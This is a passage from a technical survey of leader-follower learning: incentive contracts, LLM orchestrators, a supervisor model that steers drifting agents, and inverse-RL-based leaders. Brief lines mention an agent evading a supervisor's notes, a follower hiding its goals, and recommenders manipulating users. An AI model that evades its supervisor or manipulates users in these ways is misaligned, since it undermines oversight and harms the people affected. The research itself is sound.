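In feudal reinforcement learning, a worker is rewarded for reaching the manager's goals and sometimes for the task they share, so it loses nothing by obeying and fails only when it cannot reach a goal. A manager of independent workers must also give them an incentive to pursue its goals. In Pereira's thesis, *Stackelberg Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Environments*, leaders do this with access to the followers' policies, while *M³RL* (Shu and Tian, 2018) trains a manager without that access.

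The manager offers each worker a contract, which names a goal and a bonus for reaching it. Worker i values goal g at u_ig, and the contract adds the bonus b if g is the assigned goal. The worker pursues the goal with the highest total. When a worker reaches its assigned goal, the manager receives the goal's value to the manager minus the bonus.

In the game Resource Collection, for example, a worker values its favourite resource at 1 and the others at 0. The manager earns 3 for each resource collected under contract and can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. To get the worker to collect its favourite, the manager only has to offer 1, and it keeps 2. To redirect the worker to another resource, the manager has to offer 2 and keeps 1, because a bonus of 1 would only make the worker indifferent between that resource and its favourite.

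Workers also differ in skill, and they choose goals without considering whether they can reach them. A worker may sign a contract to dig up a resource even though it cannot. The manager then pays nothing, but it loses the worker's time.

The manager sees how workers move and act and whether they sign its contracts, but not their preferences, skills or current intentions. To estimate these, it keeps a running record of how often each worker completed each goal for each bonus within a given number of steps. It also uses a network that learns to predict a worker's next action from its behaviour in the current episode. Both feed into the policy that sets goals and bonuses, which Shu and Tian train by policy gradient. The manager also learns separate forecasts of the goals its team will achieve and the bonuses it will pay, because a forecast of profit alone does not distinguish an unproductive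 team from an expensive one.

A manager that explores by changing goals at random ends contracts before workers can finish the work. Shu and Tian instead occasionally give a worker one random goal for a whole episode. In the harder game, Crafting, the manager earns rewards only for finished products, so its bonuses for gathering materials look like a loss at first. The training therefore leaves bonuses out of the manager's objective during a warm-up period. LIO's payments can fall to zero for a similar reason.

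Shu and Tian trained the manager with a population of 40 workers, four at a time in Resource Collection and eight in Crafting. The manager did better in every setting than the alternatives, which included a bandit algorithm that tried goals and bonuses for each worker separately. Its final reward was comparable to that of a manager given every worker's true skills and preferences. In another test, new workers replaced three quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes. The manager adapted quickly. A manager that explored by changing goals at random had done equally well with a fixed population, but it never reached a comparable reward in this test.

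Performance fell when workers acted at random more than about 20 per cent of the time. It also fell when Shu and Tian added walls to the map, most of all when workers had a new favourite resource in every episode, because longer routes made it harder to tell which resource a worker preferred.

This manager comes closer than HIRO's to leading agents with goals of their own, but its workers' preferences are easy to infer. In the main experiments, the workers followed hand-written rules, valued each bonus at its stated amount, and never acted to influence what the manager learned about them. A worker could try to do so by refusing a bonus of 1 for collecting its favourite resource, which might teach the manager to offer 2.

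### Language models that direct other models

A language model can direct another without setting its reward, because developers have already trained the other model to follow written instructions. The manager writes its goals as prompts. A model that divides a task and assigns the parts is called an *orchestrator*.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) introduces the Conductor, a model with seven billion parameters that directs much larger ones. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in plain language, the ID number of the model that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that model may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it in Python.

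The reward is 1 if the last model's answer is correct, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if the program cannot parse the plan. Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that samples several plans for the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training took 200 updates on 960 problems. Early plans contained sensible instructions but little cooperation, and later ones added planning, checking and revision. The Conductor needs only its workers' answers, so the workers can be models with private parameters.

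The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models of 2025. Across seven benchmarks the Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best worker. It beat the best single worker on every benchmark, with margins ranging from 0.35 points on BigCodeBench (a programming test) to 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). The Conductor's plans can call several models, whereas each worker answered alone, but Nielsen and colleagues report that the Conductor also did better than workers that revised their own answers over five turns.

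An orchestrator can also learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with HALO, which turns planning requests in ordinary language into formal plans by choosing, at each step, which of 21 agents should repair the current draft. GPT-5-mini first made these choices, and a checking program discarded the runs that did not end in a valid plan. A small model then learned to copy the choices in the remaining runs. It succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini and cut the cost of orchestration from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. This works because a program can verify the plans and each decision is a choice from a short fixed list.

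The largest trained orchestrator with a public description belongs to Kimi, a family of models from the company Moonshot. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's "Agent Swarm" with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Moonshot reports that the system can run up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and for K2.6 it reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these figures as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced. They also don't measure how much the training improved the system's work. The public documents on two comparable products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, do not disclose whether their coordination is trained with reinforcement learning.

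Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Among the 84 works it collected, the survey found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for deciding when to stop. A later version of the Conductor comes close, because it can call itself as a worker and learns whether to return the current answer or start another plan.

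The survey also found little work on assigning credit to individual messages. If a team exchanges hundreds of messages and receives one reward at the end, the training method has to determine which messages contributed to it. A direct way is to replay the task with a message removed or replaced and compare the results. Only one method in the collection did this explicitly. Zhang chose the works by hand, so the count does not show how common such methods are in the field.

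### Steering an agent while it works

Shen, Gong and colleagues trained a supervisor with this kind of comparison in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026). They wanted to address *goal drift*, in which an agent gets absorbed in a temporary subgoal and loses sight of the task. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress in a film and then find out something about her. Its first search identifies her, but it runs three more searches about the film.

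The supervisor is Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and the agent it watches, the *executor*, is Qwen2.5-7B. After every step, the supervisor takes about 0.3 seconds to make a yes-or-no judgement on whether to intervene. If the score for "yes" exceeds a threshold, it reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a short note that the executor sees for its next action only. Changing the threshold changes how often the supervisor intervenes, without further training.

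Training keeps the executor frozen, so it is simply the supervisor's environment. The program returns to a state from an earlier run, samples four different notes, and lets the executor finish the task twice after each note and twice without one. Let R_j be the average reward after note j and b the average without a note. The advantage of note j is

A_j = (R_j − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the four values of R_j and b. The priority of the state, which the quick judgement learns to rank, is the average of |R_j − b|.

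Suppose the executor scores 0.4 without a note and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four notes. The mean of all five scores is 0.48, so the first two notes become more likely and the other two less likely. The state's priority is the average absolute change from the score without a note, (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/4 = 0.2. A state where every note lowers the score can therefore rank as high as one where every note raises it. Once the quick judgement has triggered a note, whether the note helps depends on how well the supervisor has learned to write them.

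On seven sets of questions that require searching Wikipedia, the executor alone averaged 42.70 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. An untrained supervisor added 1.84 points, and the trained one added 6.66 while intervening an average of 0.93 times per task. A supervisor trained to imitate only the notes that had improved results added 1.37, less than the untrained one. Shen and colleagues also used the same model and training method for a supervisor that wrote a plan at the start, which added about 3.2 points, and for one that checked the final answer, which added about 2.2, so the timing of the advice mattered.

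The gain rose to 17.11 points when the supervisor intervened as often as possible. Its notes can specify the exact search to run, so at that rate it makes many of the executor's decisions. The supervisor, Qwen3-8B, is also the stronger model, and the main comparisons do not include it answering the questions itself. Some of the gain may come from its greater ability at the task rather than from correcting drift.

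The trained supervisor also helped three executors it had never met, as the table of average F1 scores shows.

| Executor | Alone | With trained supervisor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 42.70 | 49.36 | 6.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.14 | 48.92 | 15.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.58 | 39.59 | 12.01 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 35.35 | 41.27 | 5.92 |

It also transferred to harder questions on the open web. Average accuracy rose from 26.5 to 36.3 per cent on the Frames benchmark and from 16.8 to 23.8 per cent on GAIA. On xBench-DeepSearch, average accuracy stayed at 49.5 per cent, but the share of questions that the executor got right at least once in four attempts rose from 65 to 72 per cent.

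Shen and colleagues then trained a supervisor for a team with five roles: a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. Drift here can mean that the verifier keeps rejecting good answers. The supervisor sees only what one member hands to the next, and can pass it on, attach a note or send it back. When it intervened at every opportunity, the untrained supervisor lowered the team's average score by 7.14 points and the trained one raised it by 5.34. That gain took 6.00 interventions per task, far more than in the single-agent test; with 2.67, the gain was 3.90. The improvement came mainly from questions that require several facts. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team did better without the supervisor.

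The executors in these experiments, like the Conductor's workers, are frozen models working on the same task as their leader, whereas ShapeLLM's follower kept learning from its own payoffs. The executor's prompt also includes an instruction to follow the supervisor's note, and its task gives it no reason to refuse. The results are good evidence that a trained leader can correct drift, but they do not test whether it can control an agent with opposed goals. Such an agent could ignore the notes or, if it kept learning, find ways to pursue its own goal without triggering them.

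## Leading a follower whose goals are unknown

In most of the methods so far, the leader has access to information about what the follower is trying to maximise. LIO, for example, needs the follower's rewards, and BC-HG needs the follower's policy and value function. If the follower is someone else's agent, the leader may be able to observe only the follower's actions. The leader can then test which of its strategies work well, or it can try to infer the follower's goal and calculate how the follower would respond to a change.

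### Learning by trial, without inferring the goal

*Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) presents Hi-C (hierarchical learning with commitments), a method for training a leader without inferring the follower's goals. Hi-C changes the leader's strategy slightly, holds the new strategy until the follower has adapted, and then measures the leader's payoff.

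In the earlier example, the leader's payoff is −x² + 2y and the follower's best response is y = x. At x = 0, the total derivative of the leader's payoff is 2. If the leader tries x = 0.1 and waits, the follower moves to y = 0.1 and the leader earns −0.01 + 0.2 = 0.19. If it tries x = −0.1 and waits, it earns −0.21. Dividing the difference of 0.40 by the distance of 0.2 between the trials gives the correct slope of 2. If the follower starts each trial at y = 0 and adapts only halfway, the payoffs are 0.09 and −0.11, and the estimated slope is 1. A leader that doesn't wait at all measures a slope of 0, which is the slope a naive learner follows.

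Hi-C uses only one trial per update:

x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n L(x_n + δ_n Δ_n, y_n) / (δ_n Δ_n).

Here Δ_n is +1 or −1 at random, δ_n is the size of the change, α_n is the step size and y_n is the follower's last reply in the trial. In the example, the estimate is either 0.19/0.1 = 1.9 or −0.21/(−0.1) = 2.1, and these average to 2. A leader with many parameters changes them all at once, each randomly up or down, and uses the same payoff to update every one.

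The drawback is that the estimates are noisy. If 10,000 parameters each have a slope of 1, the estimate for any one of them is typically off by about 100, because the payoff also reflects the other 9,999 changes. A large constant in the payoff also adds noise. Adding 10 to the leader's payoff in the example changes the two estimates to 101.9 and −97.9. Loftin and colleagues suggest reducing this noise by subtracting a baseline, the leader's payoff against the follower's previous reply.

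They proved that the leader converges, with probability one, to points where its total derivative is zero. The proof has three main conditions:

- The follower has a single best response to each strategy, and both this response and the leader's payoff change smoothly. The strategies must also stay within bounds.
- The step size α_n and the trial size δ_n shrink to zero. The sum of all the α_n must be infinite, so that the leader can travel as far as it needs to, and the sum of all the α_n²/δ_n² must be finite, so that the noise dies out.
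- The follower's remaining distance from its best response shrinks faster than δ_n.

The example shows why the last condition is needed. When the follower adapts halfway, it is 0.05 from its best response in a trial of size 0.1. Each unit of y is worth 2 to the leader, so the slope is off by 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1. Smaller trials require the follower to settle closer to its best response, because its distance from that response is divided by the trial size.

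How long that takes depends on the follower. Suppose its payoff is −(y − x)² and it takes gradient steps of size 0.1. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the best response, so 21 steps remove more than 99 per cent of it. With steps of size 0.01, the same reduction takes 228 steps. Hi-C therefore needs some bound on how slowly the follower adapts, though it doesn't need to know the follower's payoff. Loftin and colleagues proved that the holding time only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of updates if the follower's payoff curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. If the payoff is nearly flat around the best response, the follower may approach it so slowly that it seems to have settled, and the leader then misjudges its own strategy.

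One test of Hi-C used a market like the one von Stackelberg analysed. Two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 50 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 16.3 units and earns 267. A Stackelberg leader produces 24.5 units and earns 300, while the follower cuts back to 12.25 and earns 150. Over 32 runs, Hi-C reached this Stackelberg outcome against a follower that learned by gradient ascent.

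This test is easy because each strategy was a single number and Loftin and colleagues calculated the holding times from the follower's known rate of learning. The theorem also does not quite cover the test, since the sum of α_n²/δ_n² is infinite for the step sizes they report.

Both firms in this market would like to lead, but if both do, each producing 24.5 units, the price falls to 1 and neither makes a profit. When two companies' agents first meet, they may not have agreed which one leads. Loftin and colleagues propose that each agent also learn its role by trial. It leads or follows for a while, records its average payoff, and adjusts its probability of leading next time. Loftin and colleagues leave open which games would make the agents settle into fixed roles.

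Neither Hi-C nor M-FOS uses the follower's rewards. Hi-C learns from a single follower that never has to be restarted, whereas M-FOS begins each trial with a new one. But Hi-C can learn how the follower responds to a change only by making the change and waiting. A leader that knew the follower's goal could simulate the response instead.

### What behaviour does not reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. It looks for a reward function under which no other policy would do much better than the observed one, and usually many reward functions meet this condition.

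Suppose a follower can go left or take a sure reward of 0.6, and it goes left. It may value the move itself at 1, or it may value being in the place on the left at 1 and not care how it gets there. As long as the move always succeeds, a follower with either goal behaves the same way. If the leader makes the move fail half the time, a follower that values the move still gets 1 from it and goes left. For a follower that values the place, going left is worth 0.5, so it takes the 0.6.

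Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general form of this ambiguity in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state, and replace the reward r(s, b) for action b in state s with

r′(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. This is *potential-based shaping*. What the follower gains from Φ on entering a state it loses on leaving, so its best policy stays the same. In the example, without discounting, let Φ be −1 for the place on the left and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the move falls from 1 to 0, and the follower gets 1 in the place instead.

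The ambiguity is harmless when predicting the follower in the environment where it was observed. But a leader's purpose is to change that environment, and *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ambiguity can then cause an error of any size in the hypergradient. The influence term depends on how the follower's action values change with the leader's settings, which depends on how much the follower values each state it might reach, and shaping shifts those state values by −Φ.

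Let q be the probability that the move left succeeds. Going left is worth 1 to a follower that values the move itself, whatever q is, and q to a follower that values the place it leads to. Suppose the follower is entropy-regularised with λ = 0.1 and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower does not go left. At q = 1, both kinds of follower go left 98 per cent of the time, but the influence term for q is −0.18 if the follower values the place and 0 if it values the move. A leader that guesses wrong will either waste effort obstructing a follower whose behaviour won't change or miss a chance to divert one whose behaviour would.

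### Combining evidence from the leader's own changes

Halving q separates the two goals, because a follower that values the move still goes left 98 per cent of the time and one that values the place does so only 27 per cent of the time. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had shown that behaviour in two different environments can be enough to identify a reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward. Kusaka and colleagues noticed that a leader produces such evidence anyway, because each of its updates gives the follower a new environment to adapt to. Their method, RE-HG (reward-estimated hypergradient), repeats these steps:

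1. The follower learns its best response to the leader's current settings, and the leader records its behaviour.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that explains the behaviour.
3. The leader combines this estimate with its earlier ones.
4. It simulates a follower that maximises the combined reward, and uses the simulation to calculate the hypergradient in the form that BC-HG uses.
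5. It updates its settings.

The method assumes that the follower's reward is *linear*, a weighted sum of known features. In the example, the features are "goes left" and "is in the place on the left", with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. Going left is worth w₁ + q w₂, so behaviour at q = 1 shows only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. If the follower values the place, its behaviour at q = 0.5 shows that w₁ + 0.5 w₂ = 0.5. Together, the two equations give w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

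Each round of inference may return any weights that fit its own observations, such as (0.5, 0.5) at q = 1 and (0.5, 0) at q = 0.5. The average of these, (0.5, 0.25), fits neither set of observations. RE-HG instead solves

(C_1 + … + C_K) w = C_1 w_1 + … + C_K w_K,

where w_k is now the whole list of weights inferred in round k. The matrix C_k measures how much the discounted totals of the features differ between the actions the follower might take in the same state. If some combination of features comes to the same total whatever the follower does, its behaviour reveals nothing about that combination, and C_k gives it no weight. In the example, this equation turns the estimates (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) into the correct answer, (0, 1).

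Kusaka and colleagues proved that the combined estimate equals the true reward, up to a constant, once the matrices together cover every direction in which the reward could differ by more than a constant. The constant does not affect the hypergradient, and the error in the hypergradient is at most proportional to the error in the weights. However, the leader must vary its changes enough. A leader that never changes q, for example, cannot learn whether the follower values the move or the place. The follower must also play its best response every time.

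With limited data, sampling noise makes uninformative directions look slightly informative, so RE-HG drops every direction whose C_k is below a threshold and weights the rest equally. Kusaka and colleagues proved that the combined estimate then converges to the true reward if the errors from different rounds are independent and average out. That proof doesn't strictly cover RE-HG as they ran it, because the leader chooses settings based on its earlier estimates and computes C_k and w_k from the same records. A second proof covers versions that keep the calculations of C_k and w_k separate.

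### How well RE-HG worked

A two-state test isolated the effect of shaping. The follower's true reward was zero everywhere, and the leader did best by setting a transition probability to 0.5. RE-HG started from a biased estimate of the reward and reached 0.5, while a leader that never updated that estimate settled on a wrong value.

The next test was a game much like the one in the BC-HG experiments. The leader earns a reward when the follower reaches state A, and can then let the follower through or send it back. RE-HG learned to let the follower through almost every time, as did a white-box leader that knew the follower's true reward and the transition probabilities. A leader without the influence term learned to send the follower back almost every time, so the follower avoided A and the leader earned nothing.

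When the leader knew the transition probabilities, RE-HG's discounted return in this game was 20.8, averaged over three runs. An older method that keeps all past records and fits one reward function to them jointly got 21.5, so combining estimates one at a time did not improve the result. However, RE-HG doesn't require the leader to store old records, and it also works when the leader doesn't know the transition probabilities.

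In this game, RE-HG recovered a reward function that correlated only weakly with the true one, mainly because the follower rarely encountered some situations. The hypergradient still pointed in nearly the right direction throughout. A leader can therefore learn enough about the follower's goal to improve its own settings without learning what the follower would do in situations it rarely encounters.

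Another test used a simulated building like the one in the BC-HG experiments, but with eight zones and 16 settings. The leader lost reward for insulation and airflow, for unstable temperatures, and for heavy use of heating and cooling by the follower. The follower controlled heating and cooling in only four of the zones. Its reward gave one office a weight of 30 and every other zone a weight of at most 8, but it could heat or cool that office only through the neighbouring zones. The table shows the leader's average return over five runs, where a smaller loss is better. For each change to the white-box leader, the table gives the best result.

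| Leader | Return |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| No influence term | −153.2 |
| White-box, influence term scaled down | −154.2 |
| White-box, different learning rate | −170.5 |
| White-box, gradient rescaled to a fixed length | −171.1 |

Surprisingly, RE-HG beat a white-box leader, which knew the follower's reward exactly. Kusaka and colleagues stress that RE-HG did not estimate the hypergradient more accurately. With a weight of 30, the true influence term was so large, with gradients of around 1,000, that it outweighed the leader's direct costs, and the white-box leader got stuck in a poor local optimum. RE-HG dropped uninformative directions, which kept its recovered rewards between 0.2 and 3.2 and its gradients around 10, so the direct costs still influenced the leader. The white-box leader did much better when the weight was 20 or 10. Scaling down its whole influence term helped less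 than RE-HG's selective pruning, and only brought it level with a leader that ignored the follower's response.

A version of RE-HG that inferred the reward only once, at the start, did much worse than the full method. It recovered an extremely steep reward function, and its gradients reached about 10 million.

In the last test, the two agents pushed a moving point in opposite directions. The follower's goal was for the point to rest at 0, and the leader's was for it to swing around −0.8. RE-HG performed about as well as the white-box leader. In most updates, the cosine similarity between their hypergradients was close to 1, and so was the correlation between the recovered and true rewards.

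### When the assumptions fail

Kusaka and colleagues also used the eight-zone building to test RE-HG when its assumptions are wrong. When the follower's true reward depended on products of two zones' temperatures, which the leader's features left out, RE-HG still scored between −128.4 and −129.5. It scored −131.8 with two irrelevant features added and −130.9 with five. Its score fell most, to −141.4, when it could not update the three most important weights, even though they were fixed at their true values.

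Followers that did not quite best-respond caused RE-HG little trouble. It scored about −128 against followers that planned with too few steps of calculation. Against followers that reacted 5 to 35 per cent less strongly than they should have, it scored from −123.3 to −99.7, while the white-box leader scored between −152 and −154. The higher scores probably reflect an easier follower, since a weak reaction uses less of the heating and cooling that the leader is penalised for. The comparison with the white-box leader also favours RE-HG, because the white-box leader assumed an exact best response, whereas RE-HG fitted its estimate to the follower's actual behaviour.

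These followers made consistent mistakes, so a slightly different reward function could account for their behaviour. None of the experiments included a follower that deliberately hides its goals, which could change its behaviour to suit what the leader is testing.

RE-HG also requires the leader to have a list of features that covers the follower's goal, and either a simulator or a model of the environment. The proofs cover only linear rewards, and errors from inverse reinforcement learning pass directly into the hypergradient. The follower must also work out a new best response after every update, and the building experiment had 500 updates. Kusaka and colleagues raise the ethical concern that a recommendation system could manipulate its users by inferring their goals in this way.

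### Repeated play against a learner with a long memory

Hi-C and RE-HG both wait for the follower to adapt to each change, which is practical only if the follower forgets what the leader did before. In *fictitious play*, by contrast, the follower best-responds to the leader's average behaviour over all past rounds. More generally, *mean-based* learners, which include several common learning algorithms, rarely pick an action that would have done clearly worse than another against the leader's past play.

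In the Up/Down game, ten trials of p, the probability of Up, were enough to locate the threshold against a follower that best-responds each time. If the follower instead uses fictitious play and the leader has averaged p = 0.3 over 1,000 rounds, the leader must play only Up for 750 rounds to raise its average to 0.6 and see the follower's reply to p = 0.6. Returning to 0.3 takes another 1,750 rounds of Down. Each round trip multiplies the length of the history by 3.5, so after ten of them the game has lasted about 276 million rounds.

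Hi-C would have the same difficulty. After N rounds at one strategy, the average takes another 99N rounds to move 99 per cent of the way to a new one, so each trial would have to be about a hundred times as long as the one before.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, proved that this is unavoidable in some games. They also showed that any method that finds the best commitment by querying the follower's best responses to a series of strategies can be adapted to repeated play against a no-regret learner, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of queries. The growth is only polynomial if the learner, like online gradient descent, has low regret over every stretch of the game and so adapts to recent play.

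They also constructed a game with M actions in which the leader needs a number of rounds exponential in M to learn the best commitment against a mean-based no-regret learner. In the same game, a polynomial number of rounds is enough against any *no-swap-regret* learner, one that in the long run could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how the follower learns, and even a leader that can eventually work out the follower's payoffs may not have time to do so.

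### Searching nearby instead

*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) gives the leader a more modest target, an approximate *local Stackelberg strategy*. A strategy meets this definition if no strategy within distance δ of it would raise the leader's payoff by more than εδ, given the follower's best response. The leader can look for one by shifting its average play gradually, which avoids large moves between distant strategies.

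The leader's lotteries divide into regions, one for each action the follower might choose in reply. Within a region the leader's payoff changes linearly, but it can jump at the border. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) identifies these jumps, along with the many local optima, as a major difficulty in learning Stackelberg equilibria. In the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the leader moves its average in the direction that raises its payoff until the follower changes its reply, which shows that the leader has crossed a border. It then goes back, locates the border by binary search, and looks for the best point on the side it came from. When it can no longer improve there, it checks the neighbouring regions, moves into one if it offers a higher payoff, and otherwise stops.

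In the Up/Down game, a leader that starts at p = 0.3 raises p until the follower switches to Left just past one half. It then lowers p back below the switching point and earns almost 3.5, whereas the leader that followed only the slope continued to p = 1. But if the leader starts at p = 0.8, the follower already plays Left. The leader raises p towards 1 and stops there with about 2, because no nearby value is better. This is a local Stackelberg strategy, worth 1.5 less than the best commitment.

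Searching the neighbouring regions is the hardest step when the leader has many actions, because some regions may be so thin that random trials would almost never hit them. After finding one border, the method searches only along that border, then along the intersection of the borders it has found, so each new border reduces the dimension of the search by one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of actions on each side. The proof assumes that the follower is mean-based, that its actions have clearly different payoffs, and that the regions are not too small or too close together. The last condition usually holds if the follower's payoffs contain some random variation. However, the number of rounds grows exponentially in 1/(εδ), so high precision takes a very large number of rounds.

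They also proved that any leader facing a follower that uses fictitious play needs exponentially many rounds in some games. In their construction, the leader's payoff rises along a path of about 1/ε small regions. The leader doesn't know the path in advance and has to follow it region by region. In round t it can move the average of its past actions by only about 1/t, so reaching the end takes a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. Ignoring constants, a path with 20 regions needs e²⁰, or about 485 million, rounds.

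Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in security games, which are used to plan airport and anti-poaching patrols, a local Stackelberg strategy gives the leader, here the defender, as much as the best commitment. The defender can therefore search locally without loss, but it still needs an attacker that learns from the defender's average past behaviour.

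## Leading a follower whose way of learning is unknown

A defender that searches locally for a better patrol schedule relies on the attacker learning from the defender's average past behaviour. An attacker that reacts only to last week's patrols requires a different strategy, and the defender may not know which kind it faces. A leader in this position can prepare for a list of possible learning rules, fit a model to observed behaviour, or choose incentives that work on every learner in a broad class. The first approach works only if the list contains the true rule, the second only if the model predicts well under the leader's own incentives, and the third only if the follower belongs to the class.

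### A set of candidate learning rules

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader that stands outside a game and gives the players steering rewards. In its version of the stag hunt, two followers each hunt or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. When the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns 5q and gathering earns 2 + 2q, so hunting earns more only if q is above two thirds. Two followers that start by hunting half the time therefore learn to gather. A steering reward of slightly more than 0.5 for hunting reverses this, and the leader can stop giving the reward once both followers hunt more than two thirds of the time.

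Huang and colleagues treat the steering itself as a Markov decision process. The state is the followers' current policies π_t, the leader's action is the steering reward u_t, and the followers' learning rule f produces the next state:

π_{t+1} ~ f(· | π_t, r + u_t),

where r stands for the followers' own rewards. The meta-game of M-FOS has the same structure. The rule f may involve chance, but it may depend only on the current policies and rewards, and Huang and colleagues call followers with such rules *Markovian*. After T updates, the leader receives β times a score for the final policies, minus everything it has paid.

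If the leader knows f, it can solve this problem by ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise it starts with a finite set of candidate rules and a simulator for each. It can practise in the simulators any number of times, but it gets only one attempt with the real followers and cannot reset them. It therefore learns a strategy that uses the whole history of the attempt and does best on average over the candidates. The strategy stays fixed during the real attempt, but the leader still adapts because its actions depend on how the followers have behaved so far.

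When there are only a few candidate learning rules, the leader keeps a running probability for each. Suppose the followers' learning rate varies from update to update with a standard deviation of 0.3, around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the leader gives each possibility 50 per cent. If it then sees an update that fits a rate of exactly 1.0, the probability that the average is 1.0 rises to 62 per cent. Ten such updates raise it to 99 per cent. The leader's policy takes these probabilities and the followers' policies as inputs, so training can teach the leader when finding out more is worthwhile.

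Huang and colleagues tested this leader on those two rules in the stag hunt, with 500 updates and 25 starting points. The table compares it with leaders trained for only one of the rules. A run succeeds if the final outcome is within 0.01 of the best possible, and the cost is the total of the steering rewards.

| Leader | Success, slower followers | Cost | Success, faster followers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
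| Trained for slower followers | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for faster followers | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tracks both possibilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Tracking both possibilities saved about 2 units when the followers were fast, but it failed in 13 per cent of runs when they were slow. A leader for which failure is serious would do better to assume slow followers and overpay. The leader trained for faster followers failed in 87 per cent of runs, although its model was wrong only about the learning rate. This suggests that a leader could also fail often when the true rule is missing from the set it tracks.

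When there are many candidates, keeping a probability for each becomes impractical. The leader instead uses its first updates to explore, with steering rewards it has learned to choose because they help reveal which candidate is right. It then picks the candidate that best explains the follower's response and steers as if that candidate were certainly right. If some steering reward separates every pair of candidates clearly enough, the number of exploratory updates needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

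Huang and colleagues tested this method on ten followers, each choosing between actions A and B. The followers had no rewards of their own, and the leader gained only if all ten chose A. Some followers were "avaricious": they learned more slowly once their payments passed a threshold of 0.25 or 0.75, which could keep the payments coming for longer. The rest learned at a stable rate. With three possible types for each follower, there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidate rules. An avaricious follower behaves exactly like a stable one below its threshold, so the leader has to make some large payments to tell them apart. The leader's trained exploration identified nearly all the types within 30 updates, whereas random payments took more than 300. In the three mixtures of types tested, the leader then steered the followers about as well as one that knew their types from the start, and paid them about as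 little.

In another experiment, the followers were neural networks with thousands of parameters that played a stag hunt on a grid. The leader steered them to the stag after observing only their recent moves, but it had trained with their actual learning rule. In every test with an uncertain rule, the true rule was in the set of candidate rules. The leader was also always given the game, including the followers' rewards. Even a very large set of Markovian rules leaves out fictitious play, because a follower using fictitious play chooses its next move based on the whole history.

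### Fitting a model and planning with it

A leader without a list of candidates can build a model from the follower's responses, which engineers call *system identification*. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, do this with very few observations. Their leader offers small random incentives and records how the followers' strategies change. It then fits a polynomial p that minimises

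Σ_k ‖p(x_k, ω_k) − ẋ_k‖²,

where x_k is the followers' strategies at observation k, ω_k the incentives and ẋ_k the speed and direction in which the strategies were moving.

Many polynomials fit four or five observations perfectly, and most of them predict badly elsewhere. Canyakmaz and colleagues therefore impose two conditions. The predicted strategies must remain valid probabilities, and each follower must move in a direction that raises its own payoff, given what the others are currently doing. If hunting now earns more than gathering, for example, the model cannot predict that the follower will hunt less. The leader can impose the second condition only because it knows the payoffs.

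The leader then steers the followers by *model predictive control*. It uses the model to plan a sequence of incentives that would bring them close to the target without large or abrupt payments. It applies only the first incentive, observes what the followers do, and plans again. Frequent replanning keeps small errors in the model from adding up.

In a stag hunt, the leader of Canyakmaz and colleagues brought the followers' probabilities of hunting to within 0.0003 of the target, averaged over 100 starting points. A leader that used a small neural network as its model missed by 0.66, and one that used a standard regression method without the two conditions missed by 0.78. Both spent more than twenty times as much. The stag hunt suited the first leader because the followers' true rule was itself a polynomial. In matching pennies the true rule was not a polynomial, and the advantage shrank.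 With 50 observations for each method, the first leader ended about 0.10 from the equilibrium and the neural-network version about 0.20.

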